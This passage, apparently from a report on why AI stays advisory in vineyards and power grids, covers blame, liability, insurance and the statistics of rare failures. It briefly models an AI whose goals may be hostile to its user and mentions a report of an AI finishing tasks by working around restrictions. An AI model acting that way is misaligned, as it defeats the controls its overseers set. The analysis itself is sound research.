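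A regulator could let the company keep part of the saving, but this could lead it to take too much risk. If the company kept 10% of the €50,000 and bore only 2% of the cost of a blackout, it would break even at a blackout risk of 1 in 4,000, five times the risk worth taking for society as a whole. The 2% is invented, but the limits on many US utilities' liability make a small share plausible.

Defensive decision-making means choosing an option that one believes is second-best for the organisation because it protects oneself. In *C. Y. A*, Artinger, Artinger and Gigerenzer (2018) asked 950 managers in a large German public administration about their ten most important decisions of the past year. On average, managers said 2.5 of the ten had a defensive component. Four in five admitted to at least one such decision, and 17% described at least half of theirs as defensive. Managers may have under-reported,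 and those with the most to hide may not have answered the survey or passed the invitation on to others. The researchers say a major cause is teams that look for someone to blame when something fails.

An operator who orders unnecessary redispatch for fear of an inquiry is being defensive rather than prudent, and customers pay for it. The grower in the first example who refuses the tool is also protecting their own livelihood, but at their own expense.

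Relying on AI can also harm a person's reputation even when nothing has gone wrong. Almog (2026), in *Barriers to AI Adoption*, hired 450 freelance workers in the United States to categorise images with AI recommendations. A human resources specialist would review their work, and the best performers could win a second contract at double the pay. The reviewer saw how accurate each worker had been and, for some workers, also how often they had changed their answer to match the AI's.

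Workers whose reliance on AI was visible switched to the AI's answer in 26.2% of cases, compared with 30.5% when it was private, and their accuracy fell from 79.1% to 76.4%. They switched less often even though they knew the reviewer had instructions to judge them only on expected accuracy. Their fear of being judged for relying on AI had some basis. When Almog later asked workers to rate one another, they penalised three extra uses of the AI's advice slightly more than one wrong answer. Control rooms and farm advisory services also keep records, so a colleague or manager may be able to see how often someone defers to the software.

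### When blame favours the AI

In other settings, fear of blame makes people follow an algorithm. Bail judges in Kentucky already had algorithmic predictions of whether a defendant would miss court or be rearrested. In June 2011, the state added a recommendation not to require money for release if the predicted risk was low or moderate. In *The Hidden Effects of Algorithmic Recommendations*, Albright (2025) compared cases just above and below the cut-off, before and after the change. The recommendation raised lenient decisions by 30 to 40% in these borderline cases, although the prediction was no more informative than before. Albright's explanation is that a judge who follows official advice takes less of the blame if a released defendant reoffends.

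*Algorithmic Recommendations When the Stakes Are High* (Angelova, Dobbie and Yang, 2024) found, however, that judges facing re-election became much more likely just before the vote to follow an algorithm's advice to detain high-risk defendants. Afterwards they returned to their usual rate of following it, and misconduct before trial had barely changed.

Juries may also punish people for ignoring AI. Brown University's *Use of AI complicates legal liabilities for radiologists, study finds* (2025) describes an experiment in which more than 1,300 members of the public judged hypothetical malpractice cases. In one, a radiologist had missed a brain bleed. About 56% of participants sided against the radiologist when the case did not mention AI, 50% when an AI had also missed the bleed, and nearly 75% when the AI had found it.

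In each of these cases, people seem to have favoured the choice that would be easier to defend afterwards. If growers' advisers and grid operators do the same, they are likely to follow an AI readily when it recommends spraying or redispatch, and resist it when it recommends skipping a spray or switching a line. If they were instead averse to algorithms in general, they would resist both kinds of advice. The Kentucky result suggests that an official endorsement can make the bolder choice defensible too.

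### An AI whose aims are unknown

The tools in these examples make mistakes, but they are designed to give the right answer. In *Friend or Foe*, Fudenberg and Liang (2026) consider an AI whose goal may differ from its user's. Accuracy does not make such an AI safe, because the information that lets it identify the people a treatment will help also lets it identify those the treatment will harm.

In their model, a designer has to decide whom to treat. Treating someone who benefits scores 1, treating someone who is harmed scores −1, and leaving someone untreated scores 0. The designer knows only what share of each group would benefit. The AI can see more, such as medical images, and it is either wholly on the designer's side or wholly against it. The designer can limit how many people it treats and how much its data reveals. Each plan gets a score:

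*η* × worst-case result + (1 − *η*) × best-case result

where *η* is the weight that the designer gives to the worst case.

Suppose that 4/9 of a group would benefit from treatment and *η*, the weight on the worst case, is 5/8. An AI with unlimited information that treats 4/9 of the group scores 4/9 if it is friendly and picks exactly the people who benefit, and −4/9 if it is hostile and picks only people who are harmed. The weighted score is −1/9, which is worse than the 0 from treating nobody, so the designer should refuse. Fudenberg and Liang prove that when the AI's information is unlimited, any gain in the best case comes with an equal loss in the worst. Anyone who gives the worst case more than half the weight should therefore refuse altogether.

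Limiting the AI's information can make delegating better than refusing. Suppose that the AI's data can identify people who are certain to benefit, but cannot single out any set of people in which fewer than a third would benefit. Suppose also that the AI is allowed to treat only a sixth of the group. The best case is now 1/6 and the worst is −1/18, which gives a weighted score of 1/36, slightly better than the score for refusing.

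In the model, a designer who is gradually becoming less cautious should also start by delegating decisions about groups in which about half the people would benefit. If the benefit rates in three age groups are 4/9, 7/10 and 1/10, the designer should delegate them in that order. When a group's rate is close to one half, restrictions on the data can guarantee that even a hostile AI picks people with nearly even odds of benefiting, but no such guarantee is possible when only a tenth would benefit.

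An easy decision may not need an AI at all, even though people usually automate the easy decisions first. If nearly everyone in a group benefits, the designer can treat them all, just as an engineer can set a relay to trip at a fixed current.

When gains and losses are unequal, the dividing line moves from one half to the loss divided by the loss plus the gain. With the grower's figures this is 4,800 ÷ 5,050, or about 95%, so skipping sprays is worthwhile only where it is safe at least 95% of the time. Among situations above that line, the grower should delegate those closest to it first, and in a long dry spell should skip the spray without consulting an AI. Fudenberg and Liang do not work out the order in which to delegate situations between one half and the line, which would include many ordinary weeks in a vineyard.

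A mildew model built on weather data hardly has aims of its own, so the argument applies more strongly to general-purpose AI agents than to most farm software. The model behind the argument also assumes a single decision, whereas a real user could start small and learn from the results. Even when it allows for a hostile AI, it supports limited delegation more often than blanket refusal. *A Decision-Theoretic Approach for Managing Misalignment* (2025) reaches a similar conclusion by different reasoning. It argues that delegating particular kinds of problem can be rational even if the AI's values differ moderately from the user's, provided that the AI is accurate or capable enough, but that delegating everything requires a near-perfect match in values.

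### What refusal costs

The main objection is that human decisions can also lead to rare, large losses. The grower's calculation assumed that calendar spraying never fails, but rain can wash a spray off and a busy grower can spray too late. If calendar spraying also loses €4,800 in 1% of seasons, the tool's value to the cautious grower rises from minus €24 to plus €41 per hectare, even though the tool still fails four times as often. Following the tool becomes the better choice once calendar spraying fails in more than about 1 season in 270.

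Grid operators have caused blackouts through decisions made without AI. In November 2006, a German grid company switched off a line over the river Ems so that a cruise ship could pass. The overloads that followed split the European grid into three parts and cut power to more than 15 million households.

The cost of refusal is also easy to miss, because nobody holds an inquiry into an unnecessary spray or redispatch. If better switching saved a tenth of Germany's 2024 congestion costs, or about €277 million a year, the savings would pay for a €1 billion blackout in under four years. In *Coping with uncertainty*, Artinger, Marx-Fleck and colleagues (2025) made a first estimate that defensive decisions cost one organisation 10.8% of its annual revenue in missed opportunities.

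A cautious grower can reply that calendar spraying has a record going back decades, while a new tool may have only a few seasons. A flaw in a shared program could also give every vineyard in a valley the same bad advice at once, whereas growers who rely on their own judgement make mistakes in different weeks. These are good reasons to wait for evidence or limit the tool's use, but not to keep refusing it as the evidence builds up.

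Limiting the tool's use can be better than either accepting or refusing it. If the grower in the first example could follow the tool on only part of the vineyard, and a failure there did not spread, it would be best to follow it on 40%. The tool would then be worth about €10 per hectare, averaged over the whole vineyard, instead of minus €24. Grid operators cannot carry out part of a switching action, so their closest equivalent is to use the tool only at times and places where the effects of a wrong action could not spread.

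## The view that someone must first be able to carry the loss

The grower in the invented example refused the spray-timing tool because of what one bad season would cost. The grower might accept a more reliable tool, or the same tool if somebody else covered the loss.

Loss absorption is any arrangement, such as insurance, a guarantee, liability or a common fund, that moves the loss from a failure away from the person who relied on the system. If AI remains advisory because no such arrangement exists, users would probably start delegating once somebody took on the loss, even if the software stayed the same. They would probably still hesitate if the obstacle were distrust of algorithms.

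### The grower's sum with insurance

Suppose an insurer pays the grower €4,800 per hectare whenever the tool misses an infection. That happens in 4% of seasons, so the fair premium, which covers the average loss and nothing else, is 0.04 × €4,800 = €192. The grower now ends a good season with €10,058 and a bad one with €9,808:

0.96 × ln(10,058 ÷ 10,000) + 0.04 × ln(9,808 ÷ 10,000) ≈ 0.0048

For a cautious grower, following the tool with insurance is equivalent to a certain gain of about €48 per hectare, compared with a certain loss of €24 without insurance. The insurance does not raise the average result, but it removes nearly all the risk, so the grower values the tool almost exactly as a large company would.

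An insurer cannot stay in business by charging only the expected loss (the fair premium), so it adds a premium loading to cover its costs, uncertainty and profit. The tool's average gain is €48, so the loading must be less than that. If the premium exceeds about €240, the grower does better to go back to calendar spraying. The insurer would therefore have to pay out at least 80 cents in claims for every euro it collected, and many insurers pay out less. A subsidy could make up the difference, as it does for much crop insurance.

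Partial cover can make the tool worth using when full cover does not. With a loading of 25%, full cover costs €240 and the tool is worth nothing to the grower. At the same loading, a policy that pays €3,000 of the €4,800 loss costs €150, and the tool is then worth about €9 per hectare. The grower still loses €1,800 in a bad season, but can survive that, and pays the loading on a smaller sum.

### Who pays if nobody arranges cover

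Without insurance, the user usually pays for the loss. Software contracts commonly cap what the supplier owes, often at the fees the customer paid over the previous year. A grower with a €30 subscription would recover less than 1% of a €4,800 loss under such a cap.

A grower who sues for negligence has to show that the developer took too little care and that this caused the loss. A tool that works in 96% of seasons will fail in the others even if its developer did everything right, so a lost crop does not prove carelessness. The supplier can also point to other possible causes, such as rain washing off an earlier spray or the grower reacting late to the last warning.

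Keeping a tool advisory also helps its supplier avoid liability for losses. According to *Ethical and Legal Challenges of Partially and Fully Autonomous AI in Healthcare*, most legal experts hold the physician responsible for the final decision when an AI only suggests a diagnosis. *Artificial Intelligence in Cardiovascular Imaging* suggests dividing liability by the tool's autonomy, so that the developer is liable for a tool that works independently and that the clinic used correctly, while the clinician is liable for errors made with an assistive one. A crop adviser or grid operator who approves an AI's recommendation is in much the same position as the clinician.

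Suppliers therefore have their own reason to sell advice rather than decisions, whatever their customers would prefer. Fear of malpractice claims may lead customers to avoid even the advice. *Behind the mask*, a review of AI in eye care, describes this fear as a significant deterrent to using AI.

### What European law covers

The European Union's *Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2024), the revised Product Liability Directive, makes manufacturers liable for damage from defective products without requiring proof that they were careless. It counts software as a product and applies to products that reach the market after 8 December 2026. A contract cannot exclude or limit this liability.

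An injured person still has to prove the defect, the damage and the link between them, but the directive makes this easier. Once a claim is plausible, a court can order the manufacturer to disclose relevant evidence and must presume a defect if the manufacturer does not. If technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult, the claimant may need to show only that a defect or causal link is likely. The manufacturer can then try to rebut the presumption. Courts must also consider whether a product meant to prevent damage failed to prevent it, which could matter for disease-warning software.

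These rules would not help the grower in the example, because the directive excludes property used exclusively for professional purposes, such as a commercial vineyard. Only natural persons can claim for their damage, so a grid company could not claim for its own losses either.

| Loss caused by defective AI software | Covered by the directive? |
|---|---|
| A driverless tractor injures a farm worker | Yes |
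| A commercial vineyard loses its crop | No |
| A power surge destroys a family's freezer | Yes |
| A factory loses a day's production in a blackout | No |
| A grid company's transformer burns out | No |

Even a covered claim can fail, because a manufacturer escapes liability if it proves that the scientific and technical knowledge of the time could not have revealed the defect. It might use this defence for a fault that appeared only in very rare conditions. The directive also covers only products supplied in the course of a commercial activity, so a free public service such as VitiMeteo may fall outside it.

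A second proposal, the European Commission's 2022 AI Liability Directive, would have applied to fault-based claims by businesses as well as individuals. It would have allowed courts to order the disclosure of evidence about high-risk AI and, under certain conditions, to presume that a defendant's fault had caused the AI's output. The Commission announced in February 2025 that it would withdraw the proposal because it saw no prospect of agreement. Businesses still have to rely on their contracts and on national law.

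### The American cases

In the United States, liability for AI depends heavily on whether it is a product or a service, because strict product liability, which does not require proof of carelessness, applies only to products. Courts have typically treated software as a service, according to *AI Companies Could Be Liable for Violence Inspired by Their Chatbots* (2026).

*Garcia v. Character Technologies* tested this view. The plaintiffs alleged that a 14-year-old formed an intense attachment to a chatbot before dying by suicide. K&L Gates' *AI Product Liability* (2026) reports that the court treated the app as a product when deciding which claims could go ahead. Lawyers disagree about how far that ruling resolved the question. The National Law Review attributes it to the plaintiffs' focus on specific design features, whereas Mondaq's *How Generative AI Cos. Can Navigate Product Liability Claims*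 describes the question as still open. The parties settled before the court ruled on the merits.

The same question arises in a group of California cases in which plaintiffs blame ChatGPT for psychological harm. In its filings there, OpenAI has described ChatGPT as a "software based service". Another suit concerns failed advice more directly. Law360's *Fla. Pastor Sues OpenAI Over ChatGPT Health Advice* reports a man's allegation that ChatGPT's medical advice led him to delay care until he had a massive pulmonary embolism.

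These plaintiffs are suing over injury and death. Even if they win, their cases might do little to help a business that has lost only money, because US courts generally do not allow product liability claims for purely financial losses.

### Why AI is hard to insure

Private insurance could fill the gaps the law leaves, but to offer it at an affordable price, insurers need a record of past losses from which to set premiums. Losses must also not all happen at once, and insurers must be able to determine what caused a loss and limit how much customers' carelessness adds to claims.

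New AI tools lack the history, and small errors in the estimated risk matter a lot. An insurer that estimated the grower's failure rate at 5% instead of 4% would set a fair premium of €240, which would use up the tool's entire gain. Estimating the rate to within one percentage point would take about 1,500 independent results, each from one vineyard in one season. A major software update could then make part of that record irrelevant.

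Shared models make the second condition harder to meet. Suppose an insurer covers 1,000 growers with one hectare each. If their failures are independent, it can expect about 40 claims a year, and more than 60 in only about one year in a thousand. To cover 60 claims, it needs €96,000 beyond what it collects in fair premiums. If investors want a 5% annual return on that reserve, it costs about €5 per grower a year.

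Now suppose all 1,000 growers follow the same model and it fails for all of them in the same season. The average loss does not change, but in one year out of 25 claims total €4.8 million. The insurer now needs a reserve of about €4.6 million, and paying a return on that reserve costs about €230 per grower. The premium rises to roughly €422, far above the €240 at which the tool stops being worthwhile.

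Real vineyards fall between these extremes, because their weather and their growers' habits differ. Insurers can reduce the risk from hail by covering many regions, since a storm hits only some of them. Covering many regions works less well for a general-purpose model that advises clients all over the world, because one faulty update could affect them all.

Proving the cause of a loss may take as much work for the insurer as for a grower in court. Detailed records of what the tool recommended and what the grower did would help. The insurer could avoid having to prove the cause by covering all crop losses, but the premium would then also have to pay for losses unrelated to the AI.

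A mildew model with a long record in one region meets these conditions much better than a general-purpose agent that its developer changes every few months.

### Exclusions and new policies

Many existing business insurance policies neither mention AI nor exclude it, so they may cover AI losses by default, which insurers call "silent" cover. Fenwick, a US law firm, reports that insurers are now replacing silent cover with explicit terms, which more often exclude AI than cover it.

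Insurance Journal (2026) describes three optional exclusions drafted by the Insurance Services Office (ISO), which writes standard policy wording. The broadest applies to general liability insurance, which pays when a business injures someone or damages their property. It removes cover for bodily injury, property damage, and personal and advertising injury arising from generative AI. A second exclusion applies only to personal and advertising injury, and a third applies to cover for products and completed work.

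These exclusions may not reach every farm or grid tool. Big I's *Verisk to Roll Out New General Liability Exclusions for Generative AI Exposures* gives the definition of generative AI, which includes systems "trained on data with the ability to create content or responses". A chatbot that recommends a spray fits this definition. A formula that calculates infection risk from temperature and rain probably does not, because nobody trained it on data in this sense. A neural network that proposes switching actions could be included or not, depending on what counts as a response.

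Failed advice is more likely to come under errors and omissions insurance, which covers professional mistakes. In 2025, the insurer Berkley introduced what it calls an "absolute" AI exclusion for these policies and for directors' liability cover. The exclusion applies to any use or development of AI, so a crop adviser whose policy includes it could lose protection by passing on an AI tool's recommendation.

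Nobody yet knows how many insurers will adopt the exclusions. Joe Lam, who helped write the ISO versions, told Insurance Journal that underwriters might refuse to cover a risk at all if they could not exclude part of it. Alana McMullin, a lawyer who handles insurance disputes, expects rapid adoption but thinks some insurers will cover AI for an extra premium. Other policies may still pay for some losses. For example, if a logistics platform fails and disrupts a supply chain, a cyber or property policy might cover the interruption (Jones Day, 2026).

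Some insurers already sell cover specifically for AI. The reinsurer Munich Re has backed guarantees of AI performance since 2018. In 2025, the Canadian company Armilla launched a policy with insurers at Lloyd's of London that pays for certain losses when an AI system performs worse than expected. An agreed performance standard makes a failure easier to prove. But it may not help the grower in the example, who can lose the crop in one vineyard while the tool's overall success rate stays at the promised 96%.

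Farm insurers have been less specific. Nationwide's *AI in agriculture*, a sponsored article from a large US insurer, warns farmers that "when decisions move from people to systems, risk moves with them". It recommends talking to a Nationwide agent but does not name a policy that covers losses from AI decisions.

### Why the grid is different

A grid company has more protection from the cost of its mistakes than a grower does. Many US utilities limit their liability in their terms of service, and some countries also limit it by law. German rules for low-voltage networks cap an operator's liability for property damage caused by ordinary negligence at €5,000 per customer. They also cap the total for one event, at €40 million for the largest operators, which would be 4% of the cost of the €1 billion blackout in the earlier example.

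Customers bear the rest, and their insurance may not help, since many policies pay for an outage only if it follows certain physical damage or lasts longer than a waiting period. The official US-Canadian investigation of the August 2003 blackout cited estimates that it cost the United States alone $4 billion to $10 billion. Private insurers do not offer to cover the whole cost of such an event, and a small software company could not credibly promise to.

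A common fund could cover more. California created one in 2019 for wildfires started by power companies' equipment, with up to $21 billion from shareholders and customers. A similar fund for blackouts caused by AI would spread the cost widely, but customers already share most of it.

Grid companies can carry losses better than growers can, but they are no readier to delegate, at least for switching decisions. Being able to carry the loss is therefore not enough. An operator can still be blamed for a bad switch even when the company's losses are insured. The explanation fits growers much better than grid operators.

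### Makers who accept liability

In medicine, some makers have taken on liability for AI that acts without anyone approving each decision. IDx-DR examines photographs of the retina for diabetic retinopathy, which can cause blindness. In 2018, it became the first autonomous diagnostic AI that the US Food and Drug Administration authorised. It decides whether to refer a patient to a specialist, and no physician reviews the images first.

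Digital Diagnostics assumes liability for its AI's performance, according to *Diagnosing Diabetic Retinopathy With Artificial Intelligence*, a commentary that presents the company's position. The commentary argues that making this clear helps physicians accept the system. According to *Current status and practical considerations of artificial intelligence use*, the American Medical Association recommends the same approach for all autonomous AI and wants developers to carry insurance too. *Artificial intelligence in retinal care* calls the company's contractual liability "innovative but exceptional" and cites the company's figure of more than 1,000 clinics using the system.

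IDx-DR had more in its favour than its maker's promise. In a trial with 900 patients, it detected 87.2% of cases and correctly cleared 90.7% of patients without the disease. A false alarm usually leads to a visit to a specialist, and regular screening gives another chance to catch a missed case. These features might have persuaded clinics even without the promise, and they also make the promise affordable. A grower using a mildew tool has no such second chance once the infection has taken hold.

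Utah's pilot for renewing prescriptions is a less clear example. The state waived certain rules for a year so that an AI system from Doctronic could renew prescriptions for about 190 common medicines. Nolan (2026), in *As Utah gives AI the power to prescribe some drugs*, reports that Doctronic says it has a malpractice policy covering the AI.

The state also required safeguards beyond the policy. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Draft Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, Doctronic, LLC* (2026) requires physicians to review the first 250 patients' renewals before the pharmacy receives them and the next 1,000 afterwards. Physicians then check a monthly sample of 5 to 10%. The system cannot issue new prescriptions or renew controlled substances.

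A licensed practitioner still had to authorise every request about three months after the launch, according to a status update in the office's *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement*. Nonalgorithmic's *Who renews your prescription?* (2026) reports that the AI completed fewer than 600 of 2,317 requests between January and September. Insurance may have helped the company obtain permission, but human review still had to be reduced gradually.

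It is also uncertain how much the policy would help an injured patient. Liability insurance pays what the company legally owes, which may be less than the patient has lost. The agreement makes Doctronic "fully responsible" for operating the system and preserves patients' legal remedies. But Stanford Health Policy's *Utah Steps into Autonomous AI Medicine with Prescription Renewal Pilot Program* reports that the company's terms of service disclaim liability for harm. Nonalgorithmic adds that the terms cap damages and require individual arbitration. Michelle Mello, a health law professor quoted in Stanford Law School's *Utah is experimenting with a new role for AI*, says courts have not yet had to decide whether such a company bears the same responsibility as a doctor.

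Insurance that pays directly for the lost crop would therefore be worth more to a grower than a supplier's liability policy, because the grower would not have to prove that the supplier was at fault or find a way around the supplier's contract.

### Carelessness

People may take less care when somebody else will pay for a loss, a problem economists call moral hazard. Suppose the tool fails in 4% of seasons if the grower regularly checks the weather station and the vines, which costs €60 per hectare in labour, and in 8% of seasons without these checks.

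An uninsured grower should keep checking, because the extra failures from not checking would cost €202 on average. With full cover, those failures would cost the grower only €10 on average, because the grower would miss a €250 saving in an extra 4% of seasons. Many growers would therefore stop checking, and the fair premium would rise to €384, a price at which nobody would want the insurance.

Partial cover reduces the problem. Under the policy that pays €3,000, the extra failures would cost the grower €82 on average, so spending €60 on checks would still be worthwhile. The insurer could also require proof of the checks or raise the premium after a claim. But if it insisted that a person approve each recommendation, the AI would stay advisory even though the grower had insurance.

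An AI system's maker has a reason to prevent failures if it must pay for them, but insurance weakens that reason unless the premium depends on the system's record. Law360's *Senate Panel Seeks To Hold AI Giants Liable For Rogue Hacks* reports a bipartisan push in the US Senate to hold both makers and users civilly and criminally liable for the misuse of advanced AI models. Criminal penalties are hard to pass on to an insurer, so they might make both groups more careful, but they could also make users less willing to delegate.

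### Harm that money does not repair

Insurance works best when money can replace what someone has lost. A payment of €4,800 almost restores the grower's finances, although the grower may not win back a winery that has found another supplier. A patient who goes blind after a missed diagnosis can receive money for care and lost income, but the money cannot restore their sight. A long blackout can kill people who depend on medical equipment at home, and a payment to their families does not undo the harm.

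A large enough fund could pay compensation in all these cases. It would settle who pays afterwards, but not whether it was acceptable to expose the patient or the household to the risk, especially if they had no say in the decision.

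## The view that performance is unproven where failure matters

Insurers struggle to price cover for new AI tools because the tools have no record of losses. The lack of a record also gives growers and grid operators a reason to use a tool for advice only. When developers report that a tool performs well, they usually mean that it did well on average and in test conditions. Users need to know how often it fails when failure would cause large losses, but restrictions on data may prevent anyone from finding out.

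An average score can hide those failures. A tool that handles every ordinary hour on the grid correctly but fails in every emergency still scores 99.9% if emergencies make up one hour in a thousand. Test scores also cover only the task itself, so they miss cases where an AI finishes its task by working around a restriction. Anthropic's October 2026 report on unintended actions by its model Claude shows this kind of failure.

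### How much a clean record proves

A tool that has never failed in testing may have been lucky. If its true failure rate is *p*, the chance that it gets through *n* independent trials without a failure is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. By the usual 95% standard, the highest failure rate that a clean record leaves plausible is the one at which this chance falls to 5%:

(1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05, so *p* ≈ 3 ÷ *n*

Statisticians call this the rule of three. *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* takes the rule from a 1983 paper by Hanley and recommends it to surgeons. They might otherwise assume that a technique is safe because no patient has yet been harmed. After 30 operations without a complication, the true complication rate could still be about 10%.

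In the earlier grid example, a switching tool was worth using only if it caused a blackout less than once in 20,000 actions. Showing that would take about 60,000 actions without a blackout, or more than 16 years at ten actions a day. Similarly, a grower would need 75 seasons without a failure to show that a mildew tool fails in fewer than 1 season in 25.

Good tools will often fail to meet this standard. A tool that fails in 1 season in 50, half the permitted rate, has only a 22% chance of getting through 75 seasons without a failure. One failure raises the requirement to nearly 120 seasons, and most developers will have changed the software long before then.

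### Plots that share the same weather

A developer could try to save time by testing the mildew tool on 25 plots for three seasons, which makes 75 results. But plots in one valley get the same rain, so the tool tends to succeed or fail on all of them together. A standard correction estimates how many independent trials the results are worth:

independent trials = total results ÷ (1 + (*m* − 1) × *ρ*)

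where *m* is the number of plots in each season and *ρ* is the correlation between their results, from 0 (unrelated) to 1 (identical). If all 75 results are clean, they support the following conclusions:

| Correlation between plots | Independent trials | Highest plausible failure rate |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 75 | 4% |
| 0.1 | 22 | 13% |
| 0.5 | 6 | 40% |
| 1 | 3 | 63% |

Adding plots helps little. If the correlation between plots is 0.5, one season in one valley can never provide more evidence than two independent trials, even with a thousand plots.

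A trial may also miss the seasons in which a tool fails. Suppose a tool fails only in very wet years, which come once in ten, and fails 40% of the time in those years. Its overall failure rate is 4%, but a three-year trial has a 73% chance of including no very wet year, in which case the developer would report a perfect record. The Bordeaux trial of the spore-imaging device has this weakness because it took place in a fairly dry summer. For the 80 pooled experiments on spray-timing software, the number of different seasons and regions matters more than the number of experiments.

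### Too few blackouts to learn from

North America had 646 documented blackouts between 1984 and 2002, about 34 a year, according to *Blackouts, risk, and fat-tailed distributions*. Most were small. Blackouts at least ten times as large, measured by the power lost, were only about ten times as rare, so their size offset their rarity. The paper concludes that large blackouts carry much more of the total risk than small ones, which would follow if damage grows faster than the power lost. AI developers have hundreds of examples of smaller blackouts but very few like the one of August 2003.

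The cost of a large blackout is just as hard to estimate. *Logarithmic resilience risk metrics that address the huge variations in blackout cost* (2025) models the cost with a probability distribution whose average is infinite. Real losses are bounded, but under such a distribution the average of past costs never stabilizes, because one new event can outweigh all the earlier ones. *Measuring outage resilience in a distribution system with the number of outages* (2026) reports considerable uncertainty about blackouts larger than any yet observed, but argues that a rough estimate is better than ignoring them. The 1 in 20,000 figure assumed that a blackout costs €1 billion. If it costs €10 billion, the limit falls to 1 in 200,000 and the operator needs 600,000 clean trials.

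Past blackouts can also be a poor guide to the next one. On 28 April 2025, mainland Spain and Portugal lost power. ENTSO-E (2026), the association of European transmission system operators, published the findings of a 49-member expert panel, which blamed many interacting factors, including oscillations, gaps in voltage control and generators that disconnected. Voltage rose quickly, and more generators then disconnected in a cascade. According to ENTSO-E's *28 April 2025 Blackout*, this combination had never before contributed to a blackout in continental Europe's grid, so an AI trained on all of that grid's earlier blackouts would have had no example of it.

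### Why grid data are closed

After the attacks of 11 September 2001, the Federal Energy Regulatory Commission (FERC), which regulates interstate transmission, withdrew public access to detailed models of the US transmission system. FERC now protects engineering and design details that could help someone plan an attack. In *GridForge*, Snodgrass, Overbye and colleagues (2026) consider the concern well founded, because attackers are more effective when they know how a network fits together and the properties of its components. A switching tool needs the same two kinds of information to predict what a switch will do.

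Researchers with a valid reason can request the grid models but cannot publish them with their results, so another team cannot easily repeat the test. *Building Power Grid Models from Open Data* (2026) adds that NERC's security standards further restrict access.

The rules on access to grid data may become stricter. In the *Petition for Rulemaking Regarding Improvements to Protections for Critical Energy/Electric Infrastructure Information* (2026), six US and Canadian grid operators and eight US utilities asked FERC for stronger safeguards. They cite a 2022 attack on the engineering firm Sargent & Lundy that exposed transmission data and model files, and they expect AI to make attacks more common and sophisticated. Advances in AI are therefore one reason for restricting data that researchers could use to test whether AI is fit to run a grid. The petitioners acknowledge that researchers need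 timely access and that excessive protection could hold back innovation.

Incident records are hard to obtain even for official investigators. A month after the Iberian blackout, ENTSO-E asked the Spanish government for help getting data from power generators and local distribution companies (*Data Collection for the investigation of the 28 April 2025 Iberian Blackout*, 2025). The companies were reluctant to share it, citing confidentiality, even though EU law required the investigation and ENTSO-E promised to keep the data secret. A software developer has a much weaker claim to see such records.

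These restrictions affect outsiders more than they affect grid companies, which can test a tool against their own network models and logs. But any one company sees few severe disturbances, and events on a neighbour's network can affect its own. Another company thinking of buying the same tool might also have to take the test results on trust.

### Training on invented grids

Developers outside the grid companies mostly use synthetic grids, which imitate real networks without copying them. Competitions for grid-control AI also run on simulated networks. *EPIGRIDS* (Snodgrass, Greene and colleagues, 2026) documents seven synthetic grids, the largest of which has 78,484 buses, the points where lines, generators and customers connect. Its versions of the eastern and western US networks are 9% and 16% denser than the real ones, while versions built by the more common method are within 6% of the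 real density.

A network laid out like a real power grid may not behave like one. Snodgrass, Overbye and colleagues tested partly finished networks whose pattern of connections resembled that of real grids. Generators could meet demand without overloading any line in 79% of scenarios on the network for the upper Midwest, but in fewer than 1% on the one for the Tennessee Valley.

Most machine-learning datasets for power grids start from a handful of base networks and then vary the demand or take lines out of service, so even a million samples come from the same few grids. *EPIGRIDS* calls it an open question whether a model trained on such data works on grids built by a different method, and a real grid differs from all of them.

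Some datasets are closer to real grids. Researchers can use altered data from European networks and snapshots of the French grid from 2013, and *Building Power Grid Models from Open Data* reconstructs networks from the public map OpenStreetMap. These sources leave out much of what an operator sees in real time, and the French snapshots predate much of today's solar power.

### Who holds a farm's data

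Farm data are scattered among several owners. A modern tractor or milking robot commonly sends its readings to the manufacturer's servers, while a laboratory or adviser holds the soil tests and the farmer keeps the spray diary. To learn whether advice on mildew worked, a developer has to match records like these with the state of the vines and the harvest.

Farmers have reasons not to share their data. *Artificial intelligence in farming* (Gardezi, Joshi and colleagues, 2023) reports that many worry about who will own and share it, how companies will store it and who will benefit. *Factors influencing the adoption of AI-based technology in agriculture*, a thesis on a pest-detection app, found in focus groups that the three strongest influences on adoption were data ownership, ease of use and higher net returns. A farmer might fear, for example, that a landlord who saw good yields would raise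 the rent.

Industry codes were the first response. The American Farm Bureau Federation and a group of technology companies agreed on principles for farm data in 2014, and European farming and machinery associations signed a code of conduct in 2018. Both favour farmers' control over data from their farms, but they are voluntary and depend on the contracts companies choose to offer.

The EU's Data Act, which has applied since September 2025, turned part of this into law. Users of connected machines can obtain the data their machines generate and have the manufacturer send it to another firm. The manufacturer needs a contract with the user before it can use non-personal data itself. The right covers raw and lightly processed readings, but generally not the manufacturer's conclusions from them. The Act makes it easier to pool data but doesn't require farmers to share any.

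Gaps in the records matter most to growers whose land is unusual. Suppose four-fifths of a region's vineyards lie on the valley floor, where a mildew tool fails in 1% of seasons, and the rest lie on damp slopes, where it fails in 16%. The average failure rate is 4%. If only valley growers share their records, the developer will honestly report a rate of 1%, and growers on the slopes will be right to distrust it.

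### What crop advisers chose

Gardezi also led a discrete choice experiment with more than 2,000 certified crop advisers across North America. The advisers chose between AI tools that differed in cost, accuracy, spatial precision (how finely they distinguish one part of a field from another), data requirements and data ownership. Researchers inferred from these choices how much each feature mattered to the advisers.

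The University of Vermont reports that advisers preferred tools that used satellite data and needed few manual inputs over "ultra-accurate" ones that required extensive farm data. Cost and control of data were among the strongest influences on their choices. Tools that left users with full or shared control of the data ranked far higher than those that gave a company exclusive ownership. Advisers optimistic about AI were more willing to accept heavy data requirements, while those worried about misuse of farmers' data remained sceptical.

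The choices were hypothetical, and advisers may have discounted accuracy claims they could not check. They also wanted to adjust tools to local conditions and verify the advice in the field. This is hard to reconcile with their preference for fewer inputs, because local testing requires someone to collect local records.

### Data that create liability

Some businesses may prefer not to have the data. Alexander, Smith and Ivanek (2023), in *Safer not to know?*, give the example of a camera system that finds weeds or ripe fruit but can also reveal faecal contamination. Once a farm knows about the contamination, it must pay to deal with it or risk a negligence claim for ignoring it, while a farm without the camera faces less liability. If the added costs exceed what the system saves, a farm that considers only its own finances will not buy it, so detecting hazards well can make a system harder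 to sell.

Alexander and colleagues base this on interviews with 66 researchers and others, most of them connected with the food system. Only a few raised the problem, and the interviews did not measure how often it decides a purchase. Some companies seem to do the opposite and collect as much as they can to protect their reputation. The article suggests a trial period with more lenient liability for firms that adopt such tools. It also discusses a tougher approach, in which a court could presume a firm was careless if it had declined a tool that might have revealed the danger.

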